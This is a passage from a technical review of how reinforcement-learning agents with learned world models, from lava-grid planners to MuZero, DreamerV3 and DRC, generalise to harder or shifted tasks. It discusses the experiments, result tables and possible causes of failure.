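| Staged planner | Learns and freezes the model first, then looks ahead | Learns later and less well | Below the bottleneck planner, even with extra training |
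| Single-vector planner | Looks ahead from one list of numbers for the whole board | Performs very badly | Tells little, because it had not learned the task |

### Success on the turned boards

The two main planners and the model-free agent all converged to near-optimal success rates on the training distribution, and Zhao reports overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Their differences on the turned boards therefore come from what each agent learned about the original task, or from what each could do at test time, and not from one agent having learned that task better.

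The bottleneck planner had the highest success rate at every lava density. Zhao and colleagues plot the success rates without tabulating them, so the firm results are the agents' ranking and the significance of the differences between them. The planner kept its lead as density rose from 0.25 to 0.55, but this does not mean that it succeeded as often at 0.55 as at 0.25.

Switching off search at test time shows how much of the planners' advantage comes from looking ahead on the unfamiliar board. Zhao concludes that decision-time planning reduces the generalisation gap. Even without search, the planners did better than the model-free agent. Zhao credits this to planning during training, which improved both the value estimates and the state representation.

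That explanation is plausible but incomplete. These planners update their value estimates only from real transitions, so planning during training can help only indirectly, by changing which states the agent visits. Unlike the model-free agent, they also learn to predict states, rewards and episode ends, which shapes the encoder that the value estimate relies on. Testing an agent that learned the model but never planned with it would separate the effect of planning from that of prediction. Prediction alone may not help, since it widened the gap in the throwing task of Zhang, Ballas and Pineau.

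The staged planner gives some evidence that the encoder should learn from the value-learning signal. This planner acted at random for its first million steps while it trained the encoder and world model, then froze both and learned only the value estimate. This follows an approach in which an agent learns a model of its environment before it learns from rewards. Since the first stage used 40% of the training budget, Zhao and colleagues also ran a version with a million extra steps, but it still fell short of the bottleneck planner. Removing the value-learning signal from the encoder made the representation worse for choosing actions, although the other predictions were no less accurate.

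The single-vector planner, which compressed the board into a list of 256 numbers, could not learn to solve boards that changed every episode, even before it was tested on turned boards. It performed well when the researchers generated one board at the start of a run and kept it throughout, which they took as a sign that it relied on memorisation. The agent would have looked competent on a benchmark with fixed levels, so good results on such benchmarks may not show that an agent can generalise.

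The ranking of the two main planners and the model-free agent also held in three variants of the task. In the first, a single action turned the agent and moved it forward, so five model calls covered a greater distance. All three agents did better than before, although the task was also shorter. In the second, every cell took a random colour at each observation, and the bottleneck planner still beat the planner without a bottleneck. In the third, the agent had to collect a key before it could open a chest, so what happened at the chest depended on an earlier event. The differences between the agents were clearer in this variant, and the bottleneck planner was again the best.

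### Why a perfect model did not rescue Dyna

Dyna made no significant gain on the turned boards even with the true model, so inaccurate predictions cannot be the reason. The reason is that its extra transitions came from the training boards. In the procedure that Zhao and colleagues describe, additional model-free agents collected states and actions from these boards, and the world model supplied the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended. On all of these boards, the agent crossed between left and right through lava at a density of 0.35. The true model predicted these transitions correctly, but they gave the agent no practice at reaching a goal on the top edge or finding a way through denser lava, and Dyna does not use its model at test time.

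The limitation is more severe in the later description in Zhao's thesis. There, the Dyna agent runs the model on a batch of recorded states and actions. In a deterministic world, the true model returns the same next states the agent already recorded, so the agent trains on the same experience twice and gets no new information. Neither description includes learning about actions the agent did not take, which is Dyna's usual advantage.

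The experiment is evidence that accurate extra data from the training distribution do little for performance outside it. Zhao and colleagues regard this agent as an upper bound on what Dyna could achieve, but a Dyna agent that used the true model to try actions it had not taken, or that practised on imagined boards with more lava, might have done better.

The Dyna agent that used a learned model has a separate problem. A later note in the project's instructions, in a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, says that Dyna should not use prioritised replay. This technique trains more often on transitions where the value estimate has a large error, which with an inaccurate model can mean training more often on the model's mistakes. The note also mentions related software bugs, but not whether the researchers reran the published experiments, so this agent's poor result may partly reflect how they implemented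 it. The result for Dyna with the true model is less vulnerable to this fault because that agent had no false transitions to prioritise.

### Action quality and rollout accuracy

On the training distribution, the agents compared on action quality often chose optimal actions, and the model-free agent did so most often. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because it simply takes the action with the highest estimated value. When the value estimates are already good, a short search through an imperfect model adds little and can occasionally replace a good action with a worse one.

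The agents ranked differently on the turned boards. Only the bottleneck planner with random search did not choose significantly worse actions or show signs of overfitting. These boards were no harder than the training boards, so the other agents' failures reflect worse decisions.

On the turned boards, the cumulative rollout error along the planner's chosen paths kept falling as training went on. The world model was therefore still improving on boards it had never trained on, while the quality of other agents' actions showed signs of overfitting during the same training.

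Zhao and colleagues also measured what share of the cells relevant to each step were among the objects the bottleneck selected. With bottlenecks of 4, 8 and 16 objects, this share reached almost 100% early in training, on both the training boards and the turned boards. The bottleneck is therefore unlikely to have caused the bad actions by leaving out relevant lava.

Together these measurements point to the value estimate. The result of a forward step depends only on the next cell, whichever way the board faces, but the value of a position depends on the whole layout, including where the goal is. In training the goal was always on the left or right edge, so the value estimate could come to depend on goals being there. The agents' position codes allow this because they are trainable and start from absolute coordinates. To prevent an agent from memorising absolute positions, Zhao and colleagues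 describe using fixed coordinates and shifting them all by a random amount at each update, but their main agents did not use fixed coordinates.

The evidence that the model is accurate is also incomplete. The measured error depends on the agent's own encoder and on path length, so it would fall even if the planner only came to prefer shorter paths. The measurement covers at most five model calls, so it does not show whether the model is accurate over the dozen or more steps that a winding route may require.

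The published curves for action quality and rollout accuracy come from boards at a density of 0.35 and show what happened when the orientation changed. The study does not show whether action quality fell further, or whether rollouts stayed accurate, at densities of 0.45 and 0.55. The success rates cover these denser boards, but they combine the effects of worse decisions with those of longer routes that allow fewer mistakes.

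### The order and amount of search

The success of random search over best-first search on the turned boards supports the suspicion about the value estimate, especially as random search is a weak method in other respects. With three actions and five calls, and if no imagined branch ends early, the chance that it never simulates a particular first action is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.37.$$

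If the value estimate wrongly favours stepping into lava, random search will fail to simulate that step more than a third of the time. Best-first search simulates the favoured action straight away, and an accurate model will then predict that the episode ends. Random search also tends to stay shallow, following a single path to a depth of five steps in only about 2% of cases.

Random search may have won on the turned boards because the value estimate undervalued good actions there. Best-first search can correct a value that is too high, because it opens the branches that look best and finds out what lies behind them. It is much less able to correct a value that is too low, because it may never open a branch that looks poor. Random search sometimes opens such a branch and finds a better state beyond it. This explanation is inferred from how the two searches work, and Zhao and colleagues did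 not test it directly.

The switch between heuristics also limits what the main comparison shows, because the researchers knew that the boards were out-of-distribution and set the planner to search at random. An agent deployed without such help would need to detect that its value estimates had become unreliable, or would have to search less selectively all the time.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of model calls per decision for the bottleneck planner. Success on the turned boards was highest with five calls, at 0.35. They expected planning to add little to the value estimate with too few calls, and prediction errors to build up with too many. The drop on either side of five fits this expectation but does not establish the cause, because each version used the same number of calls in training and at test. Changing that number could also have changed what the agent experienced and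 learned. An experiment on whether more search helps on harder boards would have to fix the trained agent and vary only the number of calls at test.

According to Zhao, the researchers made five calls the default for all the other experiments in the chapter because it worked best on turned boards. This is a problem because they set a parameter of the bottleneck planner using the same kind of boards on which they later compared it with other agents. Every board was new, so the choice could not exploit individual maps, and a single setting gives limited room for overfitting. It may still have favoured the bottleneck planner over the planner without a bottleneck, for which another number might have been better. Versions that selected 2, 4, 8 or 16 objects all beat the planner without a bottleneck, so the bottleneck's advantage did not depend on one exact size.

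### Larger boards

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on boards ranging from 6×6 to 10×10 cells. The two main planners and the model-free agent all did better on smaller boards, where their results were also closer together. As the boards grew, the bottleneck planner's performance fell more slowly than that of the planner without a bottleneck.

The researchers seem to have trained a separate set of agents at each board size and tested them on turned boards of that size. If so, the results don't show whether an agent trained on small boards can cope with larger ones. Neither the paper nor the thesis says that the researchers moved agents between sizes. Zhao's summary of the chapter's design lists orientation and lava density as the differences between training and test, and gives the board sizes as settings of the environment. Also, position codes trained on an 8×8 board would not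 transfer directly to a board with extra rows and columns.

On that reading, the experiment shows that the bottleneck's advantage grows when training and test boards are both larger, but it does not test a shift in size between them. The decline within each agent also has more than one possible cause, because a larger board is harder to learn in a given number of steps and the fixed search budget covers less of it. Five calls are just enough to cross a 6×6 board if the way is clear and the search follows it exactly. On a 10×10 board the shortest crossing takes nine steps, so the agent must cover almost half the distance before any search can reach the goal.

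### How far the results reach

Errors are unusually easy to diagnose on these boards because the agent sees every cell, its actions have no random effects, and a solver can identify the best action everywhere. Each of these features also removes a difficulty that world models face elsewhere. If some cells were hidden, the model would have to infer their contents. Random effects would require it to represent several possible outcomes, which the set-based model in this study cannot do. Zhao considers the approach limited for longer tasks because it plans one primitive step at a time, so both the number of branches and the accumulated error grow with depth. The constant replanning also required a lot of computation.

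The agents trained on a new board in every episode, which gave them far more variety than benchmarks with a few hundred fixed levels. Their problems on the turned boards therefore do not come from memorising individual maps. The researchers kept the networks close to the smallest that would learn the task, to isolate the effect of each component. Larger networks might have produced value estimates that transferred better, or might have fitted the training orientation more tightly, but the study offers no evidence either way.

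Later chapters of the thesis use a different design, which Zhao says captures the generalisation gap better. The boards grew to 12×12, and agents trained at a lava density of 0.4. The tests kept the densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 but dropped the turned boards. Every test density now differs from the training density and the orientation stays the same, so a fall in success on the denser boards reflects only the change in lava.

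## Do MuZero, Dreamer and other large agents show the same pattern?

On the lava boards, the agents' value estimates seemed to generalise worse than their world models. Tests of larger agents, including MuZero and DreamerV3, also show that a world model and search do not guarantee good generalisation. These tests provide less evidence about the cause of poor generalisation, and only some use test levels harder than the training levels.

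### What search contributes to MuZero

In 2020, DeepMind researchers altered MuZero piece by piece to find out what its search contributes. Their paper, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, covers eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man (Minipacman), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid).

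The researchers tested separately how search helped MuZero produce training targets for the policy, choose actions during training, and choose actions at test time. They rescaled the results so that an untrained agent scored 0% and the full MuZero 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead for its training targets, and acted without search, had a median score of 46.7%. This rose to 68.5% with deeper search for the training targets alone, 66.7% with search for choosing training actions alone, and 90.3% with both. Search at test time accounted for the rest. It mattered a lot in Acrobot and Go, where agents without it scored 33% and 56%, but made almost no difference in Hero or Minipacman.

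These comparisons tested MuZero on the same tasks it was trained on, so they show only that search helps it mainly during learning. The researchers then changed how trained agents searched. Raising the budget from the usual 10–50 simulations per move to 625 lowered the median reward by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because prediction errors built up. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the reward at 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed information that the agent could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

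Changing the order of search hurt performance the most. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to choose which branches to explore. When the researchers replaced this with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, performance collapsed, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so with five model calls the agent tries each action once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This agent did much worse than one that followed its learned policy without search. The simulator's predictions were correct, so the errors must have come from the value estimates. The researchers suggest that these estimates are unreliable for states that the agent reaches only through actions it rarely takes.

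Value estimates misled both MuZero and the planner on the lava boards, where searching in random order beat following the estimates. MuZero can usually avoid the problem because its learned policy keeps the search among familiar states, while the lava planner had no separate policy to guide it. MuZero's value errors also appeared on its training tasks, so they do not require a change of distribution.

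### New mazes in Minipacman

Only one of the eight tasks tested generalisation to new levels. The researchers trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made standard maze. The standard maze is out-of-distribution, but nothing suggests it is harder. It is the same size as the generated mazes, 15×19 cells, and starts with one ghost, while they start with two on average. MuZero agents that trained and played on the standard maze scored a median of 499, compared with 320 for agents that trained and played on generated mazes.

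On both kinds of new maze, searching more with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and performance did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even so, scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes.

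The researchers concluded that planning alone does not produce strong generalisation. This applies to realistic search budgets, since an unlimited search with a perfect model would not need to generalise. Minipacman has five actions, so there are 3,125 possible sequences of only five moves, and an episode can last 600 steps. The planner therefore has to rely on its policy to choose branches and on its value estimate to evaluate the states where they end. The researchers reasoned that if the policy and value estimate do not generalise, search cannot make up for that, and if they do, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model to generalise.

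### Unseen levels in Procgen

A second DeepMind study, *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* (2021), tested MuZero on the 16 games of Procgen. The test levels were unseen, but they came from the same generator at the same difficulty setting as the training levels, so the scores measure in-distribution generalisation, not generalisation to harder levels.

The researchers trained each agent on 500 levels per game and rescaled its score using the lowest and highest reference scores for that game. For comparison, they built a model-free agent as similar to MuZero as possible, except that it used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. They also added three kinds of self-supervised learning to MuZero, so that it learned from its observations as well as from rewards. The first reconstructs the screen image, the second (contrastive) learns to distinguish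 the true future observation from unrelated ones, and the third (self-predictive) predicts the agent's latent state a few steps ahead.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
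| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Learning a model raised the Q-learning agent's score on unseen levels from 0.36 to 0.45, although this agent never planned with it. MuZero, which also plans, reached 0.50, so more of the improvement came from learning to predict than from planning. Planning raised the score by 0.12 on the training levels but by only 0.05 on unseen ones. MuZero therefore had a wider generalisation gap than the Q-learning agent, despite playing the unseen levels better.

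Self-supervised learning improved the scores on unseen levels by a further 0.07 to 0.14. To see what it had changed, the researchers trained a decoder to draw the screen from MuZero's hidden state. In Chaser, one of the two games they examined this way, the decoder could not recover where the player's character would be five steps later from the plain agent's hidden state, but it could when the agent was trained with image reconstruction. These more accurate rollouts did not improve play. The score on unseen Chaser levels was 0.24 with and without reconstruction, while the contrastive and self-predictive versions scored 0.89.

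MuZero also failed to generalise in Maze, the game most like the lava boards, though the averages don't show it. The agent has to find a route through a maze, and MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels but −0.25 on unseen ones, below the reference minimum. Self-supervision did not solve this, and every other agent in the study also scored below zero on unseen mazes.

### The number of training levels

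The researchers repeated the MuZero experiments with 10, 100 and an unlimited number of training levels.

| Training levels | MuZero on training levels | MuZero on unseen levels | With reconstruction, unseen | With contrastive learning, unseen | With self-prediction, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
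| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MuZero's score on its training levels hardly changed, while its score on unseen levels rose almost tenfold. This is clear evidence of overfitting, because the test levels were equally difficult in every row. Self-supervision added at most 0.06 with 10 training levels but between 0.11 and 0.18 with 100, plausibly because an agent can predict the screens of ten levels by memorising them, and so learns little about levels in general. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single training run per agent, so the small differences between the three methods mean little.

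MuZero's gap almost disappears in the bottom row, as expected when the training and test levels come from the same unlimited supply. An agent with almost no gap here could still fail when the distribution changes. Most of the lava agents failed on turned boards, even though they had an unlimited supply of training boards.

### New tasks for a robot arm

The same study used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, to test what happens when the reward function changes. The physics stays the same, but the agent may have to push an object where it previously had to pick one up. When only the position of the goal was new, MuZero succeeded every time and the Q-learning agent at least 97.5% of the time.

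MuZero and the Q-learning agent both did far worse on new tasks. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks and 26.5% on unseen ones, compared with 85.2% and 6.8% for the Q-learning agent. With 45 training tasks, the rates were 77.2% and 17.7% for MuZero and 55.9% and 10.8% for Q-learning. Self-supervision no longer helped reliably. Reconstruction changed MuZero's success rate on unseen tasks by less than two percentage points, and the contrastive and self-predictive versions did worse than plain MuZero.

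The way MuZero learns may explain part of this. Its model learns to predict the rewards of the training tasks, so it can overemphasise the features that matter to them. Its training data are also biased towards the situations that those tasks produce. Unlike a harder maze, a new reward function also requires the agent to discover its goal. A poor result on Meta-World may therefore be weak evidence of how MuZero would cope with a familiar goal in a more difficult setting.

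### A drone facing twice as many obstacles

A more recent experiment is closer to the lava tests. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) trained DreamerV3-style agents to fly a four-rotor drone using a depth camera. Each agent had to reach a goal in a simulated room with five tall obstacles, without touching anything. One agent trained on a single fixed layout and another on five fixed layouts. The other two trained on generated layouts, one with obstacles spread evenly over the room and the other with each obstacle placed independently at random. The researchers tested all four agents on every type of layout, and also with ten obstacles.

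Prediction error was measured by giving each world model real observations for one second and then letting it continue without them. During that second, every model had a low error on its own type of layout. The error was higher on other types, particularly when models trained on one or five layouts were tested on layouts with freely varying positions. The table gives the mean squared error on independently random layouts after the observations stopped, and the finished agents' success rates over 200 flights. The last column is a rough check like the one used earlier for longer routes. If ten obstacles gave the drone twice as many chances to crash as five, at the same risk each, its success rate would be the square of the rate with five.

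| Training layouts | Prediction error without observations | Success, 5 random obstacles | Success, 10 obstacles | Expected with 10 at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 3.07 | 75.0% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Five fixed layouts | 3.56 | 90.0% | 55.5% | 81% |
| Evenly spread positions | 2.50 | 89.5% | 72.0% | 80% |
| Independently random positions | 1.47 | 88.0% | 67.0% | 77% |

The agent trained on one layout reached the goal on 99.5% of flights in that layout but on only 75.0% of flights with random obstacles, so it had overfitted. Its success rate fell further with ten obstacles, but by about as much as the larger number of obstacles alone would cause.

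By contrast, the agent trained on five layouts learned to handle new arrangements of obstacles but not more crowded ones. With five random obstacles, it did as well as the agents trained on constantly changing layouts, so testing it only on new layouts of familiar density would not have revealed the problem. With ten obstacles, its success rate fell by 34.5 points, and it did no better than the agent trained on only one layout.

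Zanatta and colleagues describe the ten-obstacle test as one randomly sampled layout, and a different layout might have given different rates. They also report results for only one trained policy per regime. With 200 flights each, the difference between 72.0% and 67.0% could easily be chance, but the lead of both agents over the other two is less likely to be. The equal-risk calculation ignores that more obstacles leave narrower gaps, which raises the risk even for an agent that flies equally well. No agent trained with ten obstacles, so the study does not show what success rate was achievable.

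Lower prediction error did not reliably mean a higher success rate. The model trained on five layouts predicted random layouts worse than the one trained on a single layout, yet its policy's success rate on them was 15 points higher. The model trained on random positions had the lowest error, but the agent trained on evenly spread positions had the highest success rate with ten obstacles. This may be partly because the researchers measured these errors before policy training, which also changed the world models. When they measured again afterwards, errors had grown mainly in the predictions made without observations. On the ten-obstacle layout, prediction and flying did fail together for the model trained on one layout, which had the sharpest loss of structural accuracy.

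Like other Dreamer policies, these do not search ahead when they act. A poor long rollout can therefore harm the policy during training, when the policy learns from it, without directly affecting each decision in flight. The drone also had to depend on its rollouts when its sensors were cut off in flight. On a 26-metre real corridor with obstacles, it alternated between 2.5 seconds with sensors and 5 seconds without, and reached the goal. The error in its imagined images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second without sensors to 0.048 after more than five seconds, then fell when real images returned.

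In a second real corridor, L-shaped and filled with industrial objects, the agent trained on one layout failed all three attempts, while the other agents each succeeded in all three. This matches the simulation result that varied training helps, but three attempts per agent are too few to distinguish between the more varied training regimes.

The study does not show that DreamerV3 generalises better than a model-free agent. The model-free agent PPO needed between 1.9 and 7.5 million training steps to match the success that DreamerV3 reached in one million. After 15 million steps, PPO did slightly better than DreamerV3 on all four types of training layout. The study does not report how PPO performed with ten obstacles.

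### When the rules change

The drone faced more obstacles, but hitting one had the same result as before. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested DreamerV3 in worlds where familiar actions had new results. They based these worlds on Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and keeps itself alive. The agent earns one point for each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health rises or falls.

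The altered worlds differ from Crafter in up to three ways. Terrain changes can put trees beside sand or make lava harmless. Survival changes can make cows dangerous. Changes to task dependencies can make stone yield diamonds, or require diamonds to build a table. The researchers trained DreamerV3 in ordinary Crafter and tested it in seven altered worlds. They also trained separate DreamerV3 agents in each altered world, as a control for how hard that world is to learn.

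| What changed | Reward of the Crafter agent | Reward of an agent trained in that world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| All three | 1.2 | 5.1 |

When survival and task dependencies were changed, the Crafter agent's reward fell by 9.3 points. An agent trained in the changed world came within 1.9 points of the original score, so most of the fall came from moving the first agent to a world it hadn't trained in, and little from that world's difficulty. With all three changes, even an agent trained in the changed world did badly, and 6.4 of the 10.3 lost points could reflect a world that is harder to learn. These shares are rough because rewards varied a good deal between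 attempts.

A world model that had learned Crafter perfectly would still make false predictions in most of these worlds. If it predicts that mining stone yields stone, and stone now yields diamonds, longer rollouts or a better search will still rely on that false prediction. The agent needs to notice the new result and revise its expectations. Skilled human players could do this, reaching rewards of 16 to 18 after five practice episodes. An agent doesn't need to do this on a harder lava board, so the fall from 11.5 to 1.2 is not evidence about how DreamerV3 handles difficulty shifts.

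### Planning without an explicit world model

Results in Sokoban suggest that an agent can cope with harder levels without a separate world model. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) and reported that agents trained on levels with four boxes could also solve levels with more. An extra box makes a level harder without changing the rules, since the agent has one more object to move and more ways to block its own path or make the level unsolvable, for example by pushing a box into a corner.

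A DRC agent has a grid-shaped memory, with one location for each cell of the board, which it updates several times before each move. It has no component trained to predict the next state and no hand-coded search over possible moves. It performs better when given more time to compute before acting. That resembles planning, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might behave the same way.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the memory of such an agent. The agent had been trained on 8×8 levels with four boxes and updated its memory three times per move. The researchers trained linear probes on the memory location for each cell to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that cell, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better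 than probes given only the board, so the agent had computed information about its future actions that was not easy to read from the board.

The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In one example it started with a short route, found it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering its memory directly. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone provide, since a probe can detect information the agent never uses. The plans also emerged at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

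Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those evaluations influence what it does. The agent they studied plans by that definition, even though its designers built it to be model-free. This shows that an agent can learn to predict and plan within a single network, without anyone training a world model or writing a search procedure. It doesn't show that prediction is unnecessary, since the agent still predicts the consequences of its actions.

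DRC agents may avoid the problem seen in the MuZero experiments, where search could not make up for a policy that generalised badly, because a DRC agent's planning is part of its policy. The grid-shaped memory may also help with extra boxes, because the agent can apply the same local computation to a box anywhere on the grid. However, the probing experiments used ordinary four-box levels, so they do not establish that internal planning explains the success with more boxes.

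### Where the results agree and where comparison fails

The larger agents show one part of the lava pattern, in that good performance in training often failed to carry over. MuZero scored about the same on its training levels whether it trained on 10 levels or an unlimited number, and the drone that scored best on its own layout was the least successful on other layouts. Better predictions did not reliably produce better behaviour for the drone or in the game Chaser. Decision-time planning helped MuZero with new levels and new tasks, but a large gap remained.

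The evidence about the value estimate is narrower. Only the Minipacman experiment replaced the learned model with the true one on unfamiliar levels, and the remaining shortfall could have come from the policy, the value estimate or the limited search. The collapse under breadth-first search is more direct evidence of a problem with the value estimate, but the researchers found it on familiar tasks.

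| Test | What changed | Harder by design? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero in Minipacman | The maze, with fewer ghosts on average | No | Reward, with the learned and the true model |
| MuZero in Procgen | The level | No | Score |
| MuZero in Meta-World | The reward function | No, a different task | Success rate |
| DreamerV3 on a quadrotor | Twice as many obstacles | Yes | Success rate and prediction error |
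| DreamerV3 in Mars | The rules | No, different rules | Reward |
| DRC in Sokoban | More boxes | Yes | Levels solved, with internal plans examined on four-box levels |

Only the drone and Sokoban tests involve difficulty shifts like those on the lava boards, and neither agent searches with an explicit world model when it acts. No MuZero experiment here used levels that were deliberately made harder, so these studies don't test whether MuZero's search would help more or less as levels become harder.

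None of these studies compared individual actions with those of an exact solver. A crash among ten obstacles could follow one mistake or many, and we cannot tell from a low Procgen score where the agent first went wrong. The studies also measured prediction differently. An error of 1.47 in a depth image has no equivalent in MuZero, whose hidden state need not represent the screen, so we cannot tell from the results which agent has the more accurate model.

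## Why do learned world models go wrong on harder tasks?

On a harder level, the agent meets different states, has to consider different actions and usually needs longer rollouts. Each of these changes exposes a different weakness in a world model. The training schedule can also make the model overfit to data from early in training.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A denser lava board contains nothing that the training boards lacked except new combinations of lava and safe ground. If each of the eight cells around the agent holds lava with probability 0.35, at least six of them do so about 2.5% of the time. At a density of 0.55, the figure is 22%. (This ignores the guarantee of a safe route, which rules out some layouts.)

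The agent's own skill further narrows the coverage of its training data. An agent that crosses the training boards well mostly heads towards the goal, so its recorded experience contains few long detours or dead ends. On a crowded board, the only safe route may lead away from the goal for several steps. The planner also needs accurate predictions for dead ends to reject them.

How much harder tasks affect a learned world model depends on which cells it uses to make predictions. A model that uses only the cell the agent is about to enter has two cases to learn, lava and no lava, and training covers both. A model that uses all eight neighbouring cells has 256 possible arrangements of lava to learn, many of them rare in training. A model that uses the whole board will hardly ever get the same input twice.

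Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, put this formally. They describe a state by its factors, such as the position of a block or the angle of an arm. Let $\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$ be the combinations of factors and actions that occurred in training, $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$ all the combinations one could build from the same values, and $\mathcal{C}^{\text{te}}$ the combinations in the test. A pure coverage gap exists when

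$$\mathcal{C}^{\text{te}} \subseteq \mathcal{C}^{\times} \quad\text{but}\quad \mathcal{C}^{\text{te}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}.$$

A model can still predict correctly on combinations of factors absent from training if each part of the next state depends on only a few factors, training covered those few in the combinations the test needs, and the model has learned the right dependence. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because two models can make the same predictions on every training example but different ones on a new combination.

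### Predicting what the expert usually does

Training data often come from an expert, or from an agent that has become good at its task. A model can then predict the next state well without using the action it receives. Suppose the expert always takes the action $\pi_E(s)$ in state $s$, and $T$ is the true transition function. The predictor

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = T(s, \pi_E(s))$$

ignores the action $a$ and has zero error on the expert's data. On a lava board, it might learn that an agent with lava to its east always appears one cell further south. If a planner then asks what happens after a step east, the model predicts the safe southern cell, and the planner treats the fatal step as safe. More data from the same expert would not reveal the fault.

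Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal to test for this. They kept the physics of four standard tasks and changed the goals, producing eight variants with 400 recorded episodes each. Four variants involve free movement, and the other four require contact with an object. Statistical checks confirmed that each factor and action stayed within its training range, so the variants differ from the base tasks mainly in how they combine familiar values. The variants were not designed to be harder than the base tasks, so AnyGoal tests the effect of new combinations rather than difficulty.

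The researchers trained five image-based world models on the base tasks only. LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model learn their own latent states, DINO-WM uses a pretrained image encoder, and DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three further models received exact positions and angles from the simulator instead of images. Every model used the same planner, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best according to the model, samples again near those, and repeats this 30 times. Each plan covers 25 environment steps and takes five model calls to predict. The agent carries out all 25 steps and can then plan once more. It succeeds if, within 50 steps, it reaches the state that a recorded episode reached after 25.

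| Task (variants indented) | What the agent must do | LeWorld-Model | Sensori-motor | DINO-WM | Drift-World | IRASim | Exact-state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Pass through a gap between rooms | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 99–100% |
| – Route | Follow a triangular route | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% | 100% |
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block into place | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% | 89–93% |
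| – Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |
| – Stack-T | Push the block into a reversed position | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% | 54–71% |
| – Anti-goal | Push the block away from its usual place | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% | 76–81% |
| Insert-Peg | Put a peg into a slot | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% | 71–74% |
| – Avoid-Peg | Move the arm round the box without touching the peg | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% | 81–92% |
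| – Extract-Peg | Take the peg out | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% | 17–25% |
| Cube | Pick up a cube and place it | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% | 21–30% |
| – Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper without the cube | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% | 58–95% |
| – Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% | 11–19% |

Avoid-T gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail on a task that is not hard. The exact-state models succeeded almost every time, more often than on Push-T, but LeWorldModel fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM from 74% to 11%. Unlike the exact-state models, these two had to recognise familiar positions in unfamiliar images, so part of the failure probably comes from the image encoder.

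Learned world models also go wrong in predicting the effects of contact. On all four contact variants, every exact-state model did worse than on its base task, even though it was given the state and didn't have to infer it. Nam and colleagues explain that in free space an action has much the same effect wherever the agent is, so a model can reuse what it has learned. The effect of pushing a block depends on where and at what angle the agent touches it. However, the researchers trained no model on the variants, so nobody knows how much of the drop occurred because the variants are harder to plan.

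The prediction errors show a similar split. The next table gives each model's squared error on a single call, which covers five environment steps, as a multiple of its error on the base task.

| Variant | Contact needed? | Image-based models | Exact-state models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | No | 0.01–1.1 | 0.01–1.0 |
| Avoid-T | No | 0.7–1.6 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Avoid-Peg | No | 1.0–6.8 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Cube-Hop | No | 1.2–84 | 0.1–30 |
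| Stack-T | Yes | 1.4–8.0 | 70–476 |
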